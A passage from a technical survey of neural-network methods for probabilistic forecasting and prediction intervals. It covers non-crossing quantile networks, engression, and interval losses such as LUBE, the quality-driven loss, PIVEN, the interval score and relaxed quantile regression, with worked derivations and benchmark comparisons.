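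The 2026 paper on stabilizing forecasts extends the spline approach to several future periods at once. It addresses the problem that forecasts for the same date can change a lot with each update. The full quantile function makes it possible to include this instability in the training objective.

### When quantiles cross

*Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026), a paper on stock prices, gives an example of crossing in which the forecasts of an opening price at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 95, 105 and 100. These forecasts imply that the price is below 100 with probability 0.9 and below 105 with probability 0.5, so the probability that it falls between 100 and 105 would be −0.4.

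When each quantile level is fitted separately and the noise varies with the inputs, more than 80% of observations can have at least one crossed pair of neighbouring levels, according to *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*. Correcting the quantiles afterwards can also make them cross. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) adjusted each level separately, in response to that level's past errors, in 750 series of forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths from 15 forecasters for 50 US states. On average, 87% of time steps then had at least one crossed pair.

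#### Sorting

The cheapest cure is to sort the predictions after training, which turns 95, 105, 100 into 95, 100, 105. Sorting also lowers the total pinball loss, whatever the outcome. To see this, write the loss as

ρ_τ(y, q) = τ(y − q) + max(0, q − y).

The second part doesn't depend on the level, so swapping two predictions between levels leaves its total unchanged. If the lower level τ₁ has prediction a and the higher level τ₂ has a smaller prediction b, swapping them lowers the total loss by (τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b), which is 0.4 × 5 = 2 in the stock example. The loss at a single level can still rise. For example, if the price is 105, the original median was exactly right and the sorted one is 5 too low.

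The PyTorch paper objects that sorted quantiles no longer minimise the original loss. A model with ordered outputs might have achieved a lower loss, but the calculation above shows that sorting never increases the total loss. The paper's other objection is harder to answer: the underlying model still produced an impossible distribution, and sorting corrects only its output.

#### Cumulative steps

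Most recent non-crossing networks build the order in. They output a base value b(x) and unrestricted numbers s_j(x), make each of those positive with the softplus function log(1 + eˢ), and add them up:

q₁(x) = b(x), q_k(x) = b(x) + Σ_{j<k} log(1 + e^{s_j(x)}).

*Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this layer to the time until death or relapse, building on earlier designs such as the one in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025). Medical data are harder to model because of censoring, which means that for many patients the study ends before the event happens. Huang and colleagues train only on the observed events and weight each one by the inverse of the estimated probability that a patient is still under observation at that time, so an event at a time when half the patients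 would already have left the study counts twice.

They tested three versions in 27 simulated settings and on six groups of 144 to 8,873 patients. When the distribution was asymmetric, the networks had a lower pinball loss than competing quantile, hazard and tree-based models. Their intervals had coverage closer to nominal in all six patient groups. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the ordering, since the new networks also use Transformer layers or learned spline functions, whereas the older quantile networks are small feed-forward networks.

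There is also evidence against cumulative steps. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) compared several designs on three artificial datasets, training 100 networks of each kind from different starting weights. The cumulative networks' quantiles never crossed, but their predicted distributions tended to be worse than those of networks that output each quantile directly. The paper's tentative explanation is that the sum makes training unstable. This seems plausible, because an error in an early step moves every quantile above it.

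#### Penalties and monotone networks

Nareklishvili and colleagues list two further options, penalties during training and monotone networks. A simple penalty adds

λ Σ_k max(0, q_k(x) − q_{k+1}(x))

to the loss, which is 5λ in the stock example. It leaves the output layer as it is, but the user has to choose λ, and the penalty acts only at the training inputs, so quantiles can still cross at new ones.

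Monotone networks suit the design with τ as an input. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves that the output of a network with one input can't fall as the input rises if all the weights are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease. No weighted sum in the first layer can fall, so no activation there can fall, and the same holds for each later layer. The paper keeps the weights non-negative by making each one the square of an unrestricted number. The argument still works if other inputs shift the constants in each layer, so the quantiles can depend on x in any way.

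If a network with non-negative weights uses the ReLU activation, max(0, z), its output is convex in τ as well as increasing. A convex quantile function gets steeper as τ rises, so the density can never rise as the outcome increases. This suits exponential errors but rules out the normal distribution and any other distribution with two tails. Activations that level off, such as the sigmoid, avoid this problem. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) instead avoids it with lattice layers, which interpolate between values in a learned table and can be constrained to increase with τ.

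### Predicting probabilities instead of quantiles

Quantiles cannot cross if the network outputs probabilities for fixed values. *Deep Distribution Regression* (Li, Bondell and Reich, 2019) splits the range of outcomes into bins and uses a network to assign the bins positive probabilities that sum to one. Adding the probabilities of all bins up to a boundary c gives the forecast distribution function F(c), which can only increase. At each boundary, the loss is −log F(c) if the outcome is at or below c and −log(1 − F(c)) if it is above.

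Treating the bins as unordered classes would be simpler, but it would penalise a forecast equally for missing by one bin or by twenty. The user must choose the range and cut-points in advance. To make the result depend less on the cut-points, Li and colleagues average several models, each with randomly chosen cut-points, which increases computing time in proportion to the number of models.

Rangapuram, Gasthaus and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Non-Parametric Time Series Forecaster*, use past observations in place of bins. The network takes a recent window of the series and assigns a probability to each time step in it. To forecast, it samples one step and uses the value observed then. Training minimises a sum of pinball losses over the distinct values in the window. The model can't produce an absurd number, so Rangapuram and colleagues recommend it as a fallback for automated systems. It also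 gives probability zero to any value outside the window's range, so it can't forecast a record unless the trend is removed first.

### Training on samples

A forecast can also consist of samples. The CRPS has a third form, besides the two already derived, that needs nothing else:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between a sample and the outcome. Alone, it would be lowest if every sample equalled the median, and the forecast would collapse to a single value. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two samples, so it rewards spread. Together they are lowest, in expectation, when the samples come from the true distribution.

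DistPred, by Liang, Zhang and Yuan (2024), outputs K values x₁, …, x_K in one forward pass and trains them on the formula with averages in place of expectations:

(1/K) Σ_k |x_k − y| − (1/(2K²)) Σ_k Σ_j |x_k − x_j|.

DistPred takes no noise as input, so its K outputs are not random samples. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows that the k-th smallest output should be the quantile at level (k − ½)/K. With K = 10, the levels are 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. DistPred is therefore close to a quantile grid with evenly spaced levels, although its loss does not explicitly include them.

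The double sum takes memory proportional to K², which means a million differences per forecast when K = 1,000. Liang and colleagues recommend a version that takes memory proportional to K. When the outputs are in ascending order, this version equals twice the average pinball loss at the levels 0, 1/(K − 1), …, 1. The lowest and highest outputs have no finite best value when outcomes are unbounded, but this matters little if K is large and the user ignores the extremes. Liang and colleagues report inference 180 times as fast as with state-of-the-art models, since methods that generate samples usually need a separate pass for each sample.

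Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, do feed in noise. Their network computes g(x, ε), where ε comes from a fixed distribution such as the uniform or the normal, and each new ε gives a new sample. Running the network 100 times and sorting the results gives the quantiles, which can't cross. For outcomes with several components, the loss replaces the absolute value with the length of a vector, and the CRPS becomes the energy score:

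E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Two samples per training example are enough for training. With samples a and b, the one-dimensional loss is ½|a − y| + ½|b − y| − ½|a − b|. It is zero if the outcome y lies between the samples, and otherwise it equals the distance from y to the nearer one. The network can't keep the loss low by scattering the samples as widely as possible, because it draws them independently. If it scatters them evenly on both sides of the outcome, both land on the same side about half the time, and in those cases a wider scatter gives a larger loss.

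Shen and Meinshausen also forecast beyond the training data by modelling noise as added to the input. Usually a model adds noise to the output, y = g(x) + η. If the true relationship is instead y = g(x + η), then with training temperatures x up to 30 °C and noise of up to 3 degrees, the outcomes contain information about g up to 33 °C. They show that when g is strictly increasing or decreasing, fitting the whole distribution can recover this information, while least squares and quantile regression can't. When noise enters only at the output, the data generally contain no information about g outside the observed range.

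EngressionTS, a software package by Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026), applies engression to existing forecasting networks. It copies the recent history of the series and adds different random noise to each copy. From each noisy copy, the network predicts a path for the next 24 hours. Training uses the energy score with two copies, and forecasting uses 100 copies. Tomar and colleagues compared engression with normal outputs, quantile outputs and two conformal methods on 11 architectures. Engression had the lowest CRPS for seven architectures on solar power data and for eight on electricity consumption.

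Engression's intervals were much less reliable. Its nominal 95% intervals covered between 46% and 93% of outcomes on these two datasets, depending on the architecture. For the feed-forward network TSMixer on the electricity data, engression had a CRPS of 0.025 and coverage of 49%, while normal outputs had a CRPS of 0.045 and coverage of 95%. A forecaster who needs intervals would have to recalibrate the engression model first.

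The coverage figures are also unfair to the quantile networks, which had learned only the levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The outermost pair bounds an 80% interval. On the electricity data, the networks' intervals covered 69% to 84%, which is poor for a 95% interval but not far from what an 80% interval should achieve.

### Whole paths

Quantiles for each hour, however accurate, don't determine how the hours move together. Suppose that the forecast errors for two hours are both standard normal. The quantiles for each hour are then fixed, but the operator may care about the total over both hours, or about the chance that both are unusually high:

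| Relation between the two errors | 90% interval for their sum | Chance that both exceed their 0.9-quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | −3.29 to 3.29 | 10% |
| Independent | −2.33 to 2.33 | 1% |
| Always opposite | 0 to 0 | 0% |

A multi-horizon quantile network gives the same output in all three cases. Adding the 24 hourly upper bounds gives the correct upper bound for the day's total only if the hourly values always rise and fall together.

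Some ways of drawing paths from separate quantiles make that assumption implicitly. Park and colleagues draw one random level and use it at every future step, so a path that starts at the 0.9-quantile stays at that level, as in the first row of the table. They also mention an extension of the network by Wen and colleagues that links the steps through a Gaussian copula. A copula models dependence without changing each step's own distribution, but a Gaussian copula still assumes a particular shape for the dependence.

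Models that draw one step, feed the sample back in and draw the next produce paths whose steps depend on one another, but their errors can build up over a long horizon. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) avoids this feedback by generating the whole path at once. In one dimension, a quantile function never decreases, so it is the derivative of some convex function. The method extends this to paths by using the gradient of a convex function of many variables. A network that is convex by design takes one quantile level per future step as input, and its gradient with respect to those levels is the path. Training uses either the energy score or the likelihood.

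EngressionTS also generates whole paths, and it is trained to minimize their energy score. However, all five measures in its comparison score each hour separately, so the results don't show whether its paths capture the dependence between hours correctly.

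## Cost functions that trade interval width against coverage

Unlike pinball training, another family of loss functions doesn't require choosing two quantile levels in advance. The network outputs a lower bound L(x) and an upper bound U(x), and the loss combines interval width and empirical coverage, the two measures forecasters already use to judge intervals. Coverage is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, so these losses are computed over a whole batch of training examples, whereas relaxed quantile regression and the tube loss score one outcome at a time.

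### The LUBE loss

Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues introduced the approach in *Lower upper bound estimation method for construction of neural network-based prediction intervals* (2011), and the method goes by the initials LUBE. Let W be the mean width in the batch, C the empirical coverage, r the range of the outcomes and λ a constant that the user chooses. In the form that Pearce and colleagues give, the loss is

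(W / r) · [1 + exp(λ · max(0, (1 − α) − C))].

When coverage equals the nominal level, the exponential is 1 and the loss is twice the relative width. The factor in square brackets grows as coverage falls below that level.

Multiplying the two factors is a problem because the loss is zero, its minimum, whenever every interval has zero width, however large the second factor is. With λ = 5, for example, correct 95% intervals that are a fifth as wide as the range have a loss of 0.40. Intervals that miss every outcome have a lower loss if they are narrower than 0.34% of the range. While the intervals miss every outcome, the second factor stays constant, so the loss can only be reduced by shrinking them further. Pearce and colleagues found that networks occasionally ended up with zero-width intervals.

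Khosravi and colleagues believed that gradient descent could not minimise this loss because the loss is complicated and not differentiable everywhere. They instead used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the weights, keeps those that lower the loss and, early on, also keeps some that raise it. Later researchers tried genetic algorithms and particle swarms, which search for good weights using many candidate networks at once. They applied LUBE to electricity load, wind speed and landslides, and Taormina and Chau used it for river flow in *ANN-based interval forecasting of streamflow discharges using the LUBE method and MOFIPS*.

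Pearce and colleagues showed that gradient descent works once a smooth function replaces the count of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. On their artificial data with normal noise, LUBE networks trained by gradient descent covered 90% of new outcomes with a mean width of 1.16. Networks trained by a particle swarm, with five times the computing effort, covered 91% with a mean width of 1.13. With exponential noise, gradient descent gave narrower intervals (0.80 against 0.93) but covered one percentage point fewer of the outcomes.

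### Deriving the quality-driven loss

Pearce and colleagues replaced the product with a sum and derived the coverage term from a likelihood. They call the result the quality-driven loss.

The width term comes first. Let kᵢ be 1 if outcome i falls inside its interval and 0 otherwise, and let c = Σ kᵢ be the number of hits among the n examples in the batch. The captured width is the average over the hits alone:

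W_capt = (1/c) Σ kᵢ (Uᵢ − Lᵢ).

An interval that has already missed its outcome should not earn a reward for shrinking further, so misses drop out of the average.

For the coverage term, suppose that each outcome falls inside its interval with probability 1 − α, independently of the others. The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution with mean n(1 − α) and variance nα(1 − α). For a large batch, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance is a good approximation, and its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

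(c − n(1 − α))² / (2nα(1 − α)) = [n / (2α(1 − α))] · ((1 − α) − C)².

Pearce and colleagues consider the approximation mild for batches of more than about 50. That is optimistic at 95% coverage, because a batch of 50 should contain only 2.5 misses on average, and the distribution of such a small count is visibly skewed.

Too much coverage is not a fault in itself, because the width term already penalises it. The penalty therefore applies only when coverage is too low, and λ absorbs the factor of ½:

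Loss = W_capt + λ · [n / (α(1 − α))] · max(0, (1 − α) − C)².

For a batch of 100 with α = 0.05 and coverage of 0.92, the penalty is λ × 100/0.0475 × 0.03², or about 1.9λ. Counting the points that fall inside their intervals gives the same result. The expected count is 95 with a standard deviation of 2.18, so 92 is 1.38 standard deviations too low, and 1.38² is about 1.9. The penalty is about 0.2λ at a coverage of 0.94 and 21λ at 0.85.

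The one-sided penalty favours intervals that are too wide. Even intervals with exactly 95% coverage contain fewer than 95 outcomes in 38% of batches of 100. The loss penalises those batches but does not reward batches with more than 95 outcomes covered, so widening the intervals lowers the average penalty. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and λ is 15, the value Pearce and colleagues used most often, the expected loss is lowest at a coverage of about 98%, with intervals 18% wider than exact 95% intervals. Overfitting has the opposite effect, because the network's intervals cover a smaller share of new outcomes than of training outcomes. Coverage on new data depends on the relative sizes of these two effects.

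### A smooth count of hits

The loss as written cannot train a network by gradient descent. To show this, Pearce and colleagues used their network with one adjustable weight and ten outcomes at a single input. The lower bound stays at 0.15 and α is 0.2, so the interval should contain eight outcomes. If the outcomes are 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0, the best upper bound is 0.9, as in the paper. Around that point the loss behaves as follows:

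| Upper bound | Outcomes inside | Captured width | Penalty | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 8 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.89 | 7 | 0.74 | 0.625λ | 1 |
| 0.79 | 6 | 0.64 | 2.5λ | 1 |

The coverage penalty jumps when the bound passes an outcome and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero at every point reached during training. Only the width term has a nonzero derivative. Each step therefore lowers the bound, and training takes it past 0.9, then past 0.8, and continues to lower it.

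The remedy is to count hits with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

k_soft = σ(s(y − L)) · σ(s(U − y)).

The smooth count is close to 1 for an outcome well inside the interval, close to 0 for one well outside, and ½ for one exactly on a bound. The constant s sets how abruptly it changes. Pearce and colleagues found that a value of 160 worked on every dataset they tried, with outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Only the coverage penalty uses the smooth count, and the captured width still uses the yes-or-no count.

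In the ten-point problem with λ = 1 and s = 160, an upper bound of 0.9 now gives coverage of 0.75 instead of 0.8, because the outcome at 0.9 counts as half a hit. The loss has a slope of −24 there, so gradient descent raises the bound and converges to about 0.916, slightly above the correct answer.

When the smooth count uses s = 160, an outcome more than about 0.04 standard deviations from a bound adds almost nothing to the gradient of the penalty. For normal errors with standard deviation 1, a batch of 100 contains on average less than one outcome that close to either end of a 95% interval. Under the pinball loss, by contrast, every outcome contributes to the gradient. This may be part of why Pearce and colleagues found training fragile. Their networks needed a lower learning rate than mean-variance networks and two to ten times as many passes through the data, and they were more sensitive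 to how fast the learning rate decayed.

Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, report another way training can fail. They left the coverage penalty off for roughly the first fifth of training so that the other parts of their network could settle. In some runs, the upper bound fell below the lower one and stayed there after the penalty was turned on. Judging from the formulas, this probably happens because a crossed interval contains no outcomes, so the width term excludes it, and once the two bounds are well apart, the smooth count is nearly flat at zero. Neither term then supplies a gradient to move the bounds back. Rubi and Katz now apply the penalty from the start.

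### Adding uncertainty about the model

To allow for uncertainty about the model as well as noise in the data, Pearce and colleagues train an ensemble and widen its average interval according to how much the networks disagree. If Ū is the mean of their upper bounds at some input and s_U the standard deviation, the ensemble's upper bound is

Ū + 1.96 s_U,

and the lower bound is the mean lower bound minus 1.96 standard deviations. Five networks with upper bounds of 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1, for example, have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so the final bound is 2.24. Networks trained on different random subsamples of the data did worse than networks that differed only in their starting weights, and nobody has given a firm reason for this.

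The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, so the method still relies partly on a distributional assumption. It also adds widths, but when sources of uncertainty are independent, their variances should be added instead. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the bounds vary between networks with a standard deviation of 0.5, the method gives a half-width of 1.96 + 0.98 = 2.94. Adding the variances gives 1.96 × √1.25 = 2.19.

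### The test on ten datasets

Pearce and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks trained on the quality-driven loss with ensembles of five mean-variance networks. Both were to give 95% intervals on ten public regression datasets, from 308 yacht designs to 515,345 songs. Most results are averages over 20 random splits, with one tenth of the data held out each time. Widths are in standard deviations of the outcome:

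| Dataset | Coverage, mean-variance | Coverage, quality-driven | Width, mean-variance | Width, quality-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 89% | 92% | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| Concrete | 92% | 94% | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Energy | 99% | 97% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Kin8nm | 97% | 96% | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Naval | 99% | 98% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Power plant | 96% | 95% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Protein | 96% | 95% | 2.69 | 2.27 |
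| Wine | 90% | 92% | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| Yacht | 98% | 96% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Song year | 96% | 96% | 2.91 | 2.48 |

The paper's main result is that the new intervals were 11.6% narrower on average. That average leaves out Boston and Concrete, where the new intervals were wider but covered more outcomes. Yacht, the smallest dataset, raises the average with a reduction of 43%. Over the other seven datasets, the average reduction is 7%.

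Some of the remaining gain reflects lower coverage. For normal errors, going from 99% to 97% coverage narrows an interval by 16%, so lower coverage alone could explain the 7% reduction on Energy. The results on Wine and Song year are more convincing, because the new intervals were narrower and covered more on Wine, and were 15% narrower at the same coverage on Song year. Protein and Yacht also improved by far more than the small drop in coverage can explain.

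On Kin8nm, the quality-driven intervals were 10% wider than the mean-variance intervals and covered slightly less. That dataset comes from a simulation, and Pearce and colleagues suspect that its noise is normal, which would favour the mean-variance networks. The mean-variance ensembles fell short of 95% coverage of new data on three datasets, Boston, Concrete and Wine. The quality-driven ensembles came closer on these but also fell short, even though their loss explicitly includes the nominal coverage.

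### Later versions

The quality-driven network gives no point forecast. The midpoint of its interval is a poor substitute when the errors are skewed, and it had a larger squared error than the mean-variance forecast on eight of the ten datasets.

*Prediction Intervals* (Salem, Langseth and Ramampiaro, 2020) introduced QD+, in which the network outputs a point forecast as well as the two interval bounds, and the loss includes terms for the forecast's accuracy. Another penalty keeps the three outputs consistent with one another and stabilises training. QD+ also changes how the ensemble combines its intervals. It fits a mixture of split normal distributions, each made of two normal halves with different spreads, so the combined distribution can be skewed or have several peaks.

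Simhayev, Katz and Rokach (2020), in *PIVEN*, get a consistent point forecast without an extra penalty. Their network has a third output v(x) between 0 and 1, and the forecast is

ŷ = v U + (1 − v) L,

which always lies inside the interval if the bounds are in order. In the earlier exponential example, the shortest 90% interval (0 to 2.30) has its midpoint at 1.15, while v = 0.43 gives the correct mean of 1. The loss is a weighted average of a quality-driven term and the squared error of ŷ, with equal weights by default.

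The squared error also addresses a second fault, which is that the captured width depends only on the examples inside their intervals. Simhayev and colleagues argue that the network overfits to those examples. In PIVEN, every example affects the bounds through ŷ. If they are right, the benefit should grow as nominal coverage falls, because more examples then lie outside their intervals. As expected, PIVEN's intervals were on average 4.5% narrower than those of the original loss at 95% coverage and 11.2% narrower at 70%.

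The comparison with QD+ is less fair. Simhayev and colleagues reran QD+ without its split normal mixture, because fitting the mixture is slow on large datasets, and got much wider intervals than PIVEN's. With the mixture, the QD+ widths reported by Salem and colleagues were smaller than PIVEN's on eight of the ten datasets. On a collection of 460,723 photographs labelled with the person's age, PIVEN's intervals were also wider than those of an ensemble of mean-variance networks (2.87 against 2.61), with both methods covering 95%. Simhayev and colleagues attribute this to ages being normally distributed, but what matters is the distribution of errors for a given photograph, which need not resemble the distribution of ages.

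All these tests used datasets without a time order. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepPIPE*, took distribution-free interval estimation to time-series forecasting.

Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, work with data in which the cases are linked, such as neighbouring counties or web pages. Their network outputs a centre and a positive half-width, so the bounds cannot cross, but the interval is always symmetric. The loss is

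(C − (1 − α))² + average distance of outcomes outside their intervals + λ · W.

The middle term has a useful gradient even for outcomes far from the bounds, unlike the smooth count. On their own, the middle and width terms are lowest when a fraction 2λ of outcomes lies outside the interval, so at λ = 0.5 the best interval has zero width. Consistent with this, Park, Song and Lim found a tipping point near 0.5 in one of their experiments, beyond which coverage fell quickly.

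The other results fit the formula less well. At λ = 0.1, minimizing the full loss should give coverage between 80% and the nominal 90%, but the networks covered 98% to 100% on all 19 datasets. Training had probably stopped before the intervals finished shrinking. If so, coverage depends partly on how long the network trains.

Rubi and Katz extend PIVEN so that the network can decline to make a prediction. Two additional outputs, called gates, estimate whether the interval is likely to miss and whether the point forecast is likely to be badly placed within it. The model makes a prediction only if both gates accept the input, and the user sets how many inputs it should accept. A simpler rule, rejecting inputs with wide intervals, works badly. With about 70% of inputs accepted, median coverage over 18 datasets was 94.6% with the gates and 88.7% with the width rule, although the intervals came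 from the same networks.

### Choosing λ

The factors n and α(1 − α) in the quality-driven loss should remove the need to change λ with the batch size or the nominal coverage. But the derivation assumes independent hits, and Pearce and colleagues concede that this may not hold for cases close together. If a batch of 100 consists of 20 groups of five hourly cases, and the cases in each group are always hit or missed together, the number of hits has five times the variance as it would if hits were independent. The penalty for 92 hits should then be 0.38λ instead of 1.9λ. Drawing batches at random reduces the problem, and a wrong scale does little harm if the user tunes λ, since λ can compensate for it.

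Tuning λ is hard to avoid. Pearce and colleagues set it to 15 on most datasets, but to 4 on Naval, 6 on Yacht, 30 on Wine and 40 on Protein. For the graph networks of Park, Song and Lim, λ = 0.5 gave 100% coverage on a dataset of unemployment rates and 51% on one of Wikipedia pages. Values also do not carry over between papers. PIVEN multiplies the squared shortfall by λ√n. For a batch of 100 at 95% coverage, this penalty is 210 times weaker than the original with the same λ.

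Lam and Zhang (2022), in *Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling*, turn the tuning into a source of guarantees. They train a set of networks with different values of λ and measure the coverage of each on validation data. Picking the narrowest intervals that reach 95% there is risky, because when the measured coverage is exactly 95%, the true coverage is lower about half the time. Lam and Zhang therefore require a margin. With a single candidate and 95% confidence, the requirement is roughly

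C − 1.645 √(C(1 − C)/n) ≥ 0.95,

where n is now the number of validation cases. With 1,000 cases the candidate needs a measured coverage of just over 96%, and with 100 cases it needs 98%. The margin grows with the number of candidates, since one of several may look good by luck.

This procedure gives a finite-sample guarantee for any distribution, provided that the validation cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases. The guarantee comes from the validation step, so it would hold equally for intervals from any other method. No coverage theorem is known for the quality-driven loss itself. Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, calls the loss better founded than LUBE but still heuristic, and notes that direct interval methods generally need a new network for each nominal coverage.

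The nearest theoretical result is for the problem that the loss approximates, which is to find the narrowest intervals whose coverage on the training data is at least 1 − α + t. Lam and Zhang report that *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression* (2021) shows that the solution has the right coverage on new data if the margin t is of the order of √(v/n), where n is the number of training examples and v measures the flexibility of the network. The margin cannot exceed α, so 95% intervals need n to be at least about 400v, ignoring constants and logarithms. A network with eight inputs and one layer of 50 units has 552 weights. If v is about that large, the result requires some 220,000 examples, and nine of the ten benchmark datasets are smaller than that. The result also assumes that the problem is solved exactly, which gradient descent on a smoothed loss does not do.

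### Where the misses fall

Even a network that minimised the loss exactly would not be calibrated at each input. The loss depends only on average width and average coverage, so the network can narrow its intervals on average by missing more often where the noise is largest. In the earlier example of equally common hard and easy days, the narrowest intervals with 90% coverage overall cover 85% of outcomes on hard days and 95% on easy ones. The network would therefore understate the risk on hard days, when the operator most needs to know it.

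Suppose, for example, that one input in twenty has errors with a standard deviation of 2.8, while the rest have errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. At 90% nominal coverage, the solution with the smallest mean width gives the noisy inputs intervals of zero width and covers about 95% of the others. Replacing mean width with captured width does not help, because intervals that miss their targets then add nothing to the width term.

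Trained networks do not seem to follow this pattern closely. If they did, misses would be most common among wide intervals, but Rubi and Katz found that misses tended to have narrower intervals than hits. When they compared a randomly chosen miss with a randomly chosen hit, the miss had the wider interval only 38% of the time, in the median over their 18 datasets. Most of the misses thus came from networks that were too confident about particular inputs, and the coverage count for a batch does not show which inputs those are.

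## Losses that score one interval at a time

Some interval losses penalize each outcome separately, so they do not need to count how many outcomes in a batch fall inside their intervals, and a network can train on batches of any size. The nominal coverage sets the weight of a miss relative to the width of the interval.

### The interval score

The oldest such loss is the interval score, also known as the Winkler score after a 1972 paper by Winkler:

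score = (U − L) + (2/α) · (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

At 90% nominal coverage, 2/α is 20. The electricity operator's interval of 29.4 to 34.2 GW has a score of 4.8 if the peak falls inside it. If the peak is 35.2 GW, which is 1 GW above the upper bound, the score is 24.8.

As mentioned earlier, the interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of L at level α/2 and U at level 1 − α/2. Its expected value is therefore lowest at those two quantiles. The identity follows from working out the sum for an outcome inside, above or below the interval:

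- inside: (α/2)(y − L) + (α/2)(U − y) = (α/2)(U − L)
- above: (α/2)(y − L) + (1 − α/2)(y − U) = (α/2)(U − L) + (y − U)
- below: (1 − α/2)(L − y) + (α/2)(U − y) = (α/2)(U − L) + (L − y).

Training on the interval score is therefore pinball training with gradients 2/α times as large, which affects little besides the choice of learning rate.

Other scores also have their lowest expected value at these two quantiles. For example, a forecaster can apply the pinball losses to the logarithms of the outcome and the bounds, since taking logarithms doesn't change which outcomes lie below a quantile. But that score changes if the outcome and both bounds rise by 10 GW. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves that among scores built from two quantile scores, only the interval score and its equivalents are unchanged by such shifts and penalize misses above and below the interval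 equally.

With count data, more than one interval may have the lowest expected score. In an example by Brehmer and Gneiting, the outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. At 80% nominal coverage, the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 0 to 3 both have an expected score of 3, although the first covers 80% of outcomes and the second covers all of them.

### Central intervals and skewed errors

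The central, or equal-tailed, interval was wider than necessary for exponential errors, and the same is true for other skewed errors. Suppose the errors are log-normal, with logarithms that are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The central 90% interval runs from 0.19 to 5.18. The density is 27 times as high at the lower bound as at the upper one, so lowering the lower bound by a tiny step adds enough probability to lower the upper bound by 27 such steps. Lowering both bounds this way, with coverage held at 90%, narrows the interval until the two densities are equal, when it runs from 0.04 to 3.61. This interval is 28% narrower than the central one, but nearly all the errors it misses are above the upper bound.

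The central interval has a better expected interval score (8.4) than the shortest one (9.2), because outcomes above 3.61 are common and often exceed it by a lot.

Anand (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in SVM prediction*, points out that finding the narrowest interval with the pinball loss requires fitting two quantiles for every pair of levels tried. Two newer losses are designed to avoid that search.

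### Relaxed quantile regression

Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, build a loss from the product of the two errors, κ = (y − L)(y − U). The product is negative when the outcome lies between the bounds and positive when it lies outside. The loss is

(1 − α) κ if κ ≥ 0, and −α κ if κ < 0.

For the operator's 90% interval, a peak of 35.2 GW gives κ = 5.8 × 1.0 = 5.8 and a loss of 5.22. A peak of 33.2 GW gives κ = 3.8 × (−1.0) = −3.8 and a loss of 0.38. Swapping L and U leaves κ unchanged, so either output can serve as the lower bound.

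Pouplin and colleagues prove that the bounds with the lowest expected loss have coverage 1 − α. The proof sets the derivatives with respect to L and U to zero:

(1 − α) E[y − U] = E[(y − U) · 1{inside}],

(1 − α) E[y − L] = E[(y − L) · 1{inside}],

where 1{inside} is 1 if the outcome lies inside the interval and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (1 − α)(U − L) = P(inside)(U − L), so the coverage is 1 − α unless the interval has zero width. A zero-width interval at the mean also satisfies both equations, but it is a saddle point, and widening it lowers the loss.

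Putting the coverage back into either equation gives another condition:

E[y | inside] = E[y] = E[y | outside].

Under the loss proposed by Pouplin and colleagues, the mean outcome inside the interval must equal the mean outcome outside it, so both must equal the overall mean. Only one interval with the right coverage can meet this condition, because sliding an interval upwards at fixed coverage always raises the mean inside it. Pouplin and colleagues, however, say that their loss largely does not distinguish among intervals with the right coverage.

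That position is the central interval when errors are symmetric, but it can give a much wider interval when they are skewed. A long upper tail raises the overall mean, so the interval has to extend far into the tail before the mean of the errors inside it is equally high. With the log-normal errors above, the relaxed 90% interval runs from 0.26 to 10.37, twice the width of the central one.

Outliers have the same effect. Suppose 98% of outcomes are standard normal and 2% lie close to 20. Pinball training at 90% gives an interval from −1.64 to 1.87. The relaxed loss puts the upper bound at about 20, because the outcomes outside the interval would otherwise have too high a mean. If someone mistypes a peak as 352 GW, the pinball derivative for the upper bound is no larger than for any other peak above that bound. The relaxed loss multiplies the derivative by the distance from the peak to the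 lower bound, which makes it 56 times as large as for a peak of 35.2 GW.

Pouplin and colleagues also state that coverage on new data is right on average, with a variance of at most 1/(4N) for N training examples. The proof treats the trained bounds as independent of those examples, so it does not account for overfitting.

### The width term

Pouplin and colleagues add λ(U − L)²/2 to the loss to favour narrow intervals. This lowers the coverage at the minimum of the loss by 2λ, so they raise the level in the loss from 1 − α to 1 − α + 2λ to compensate.

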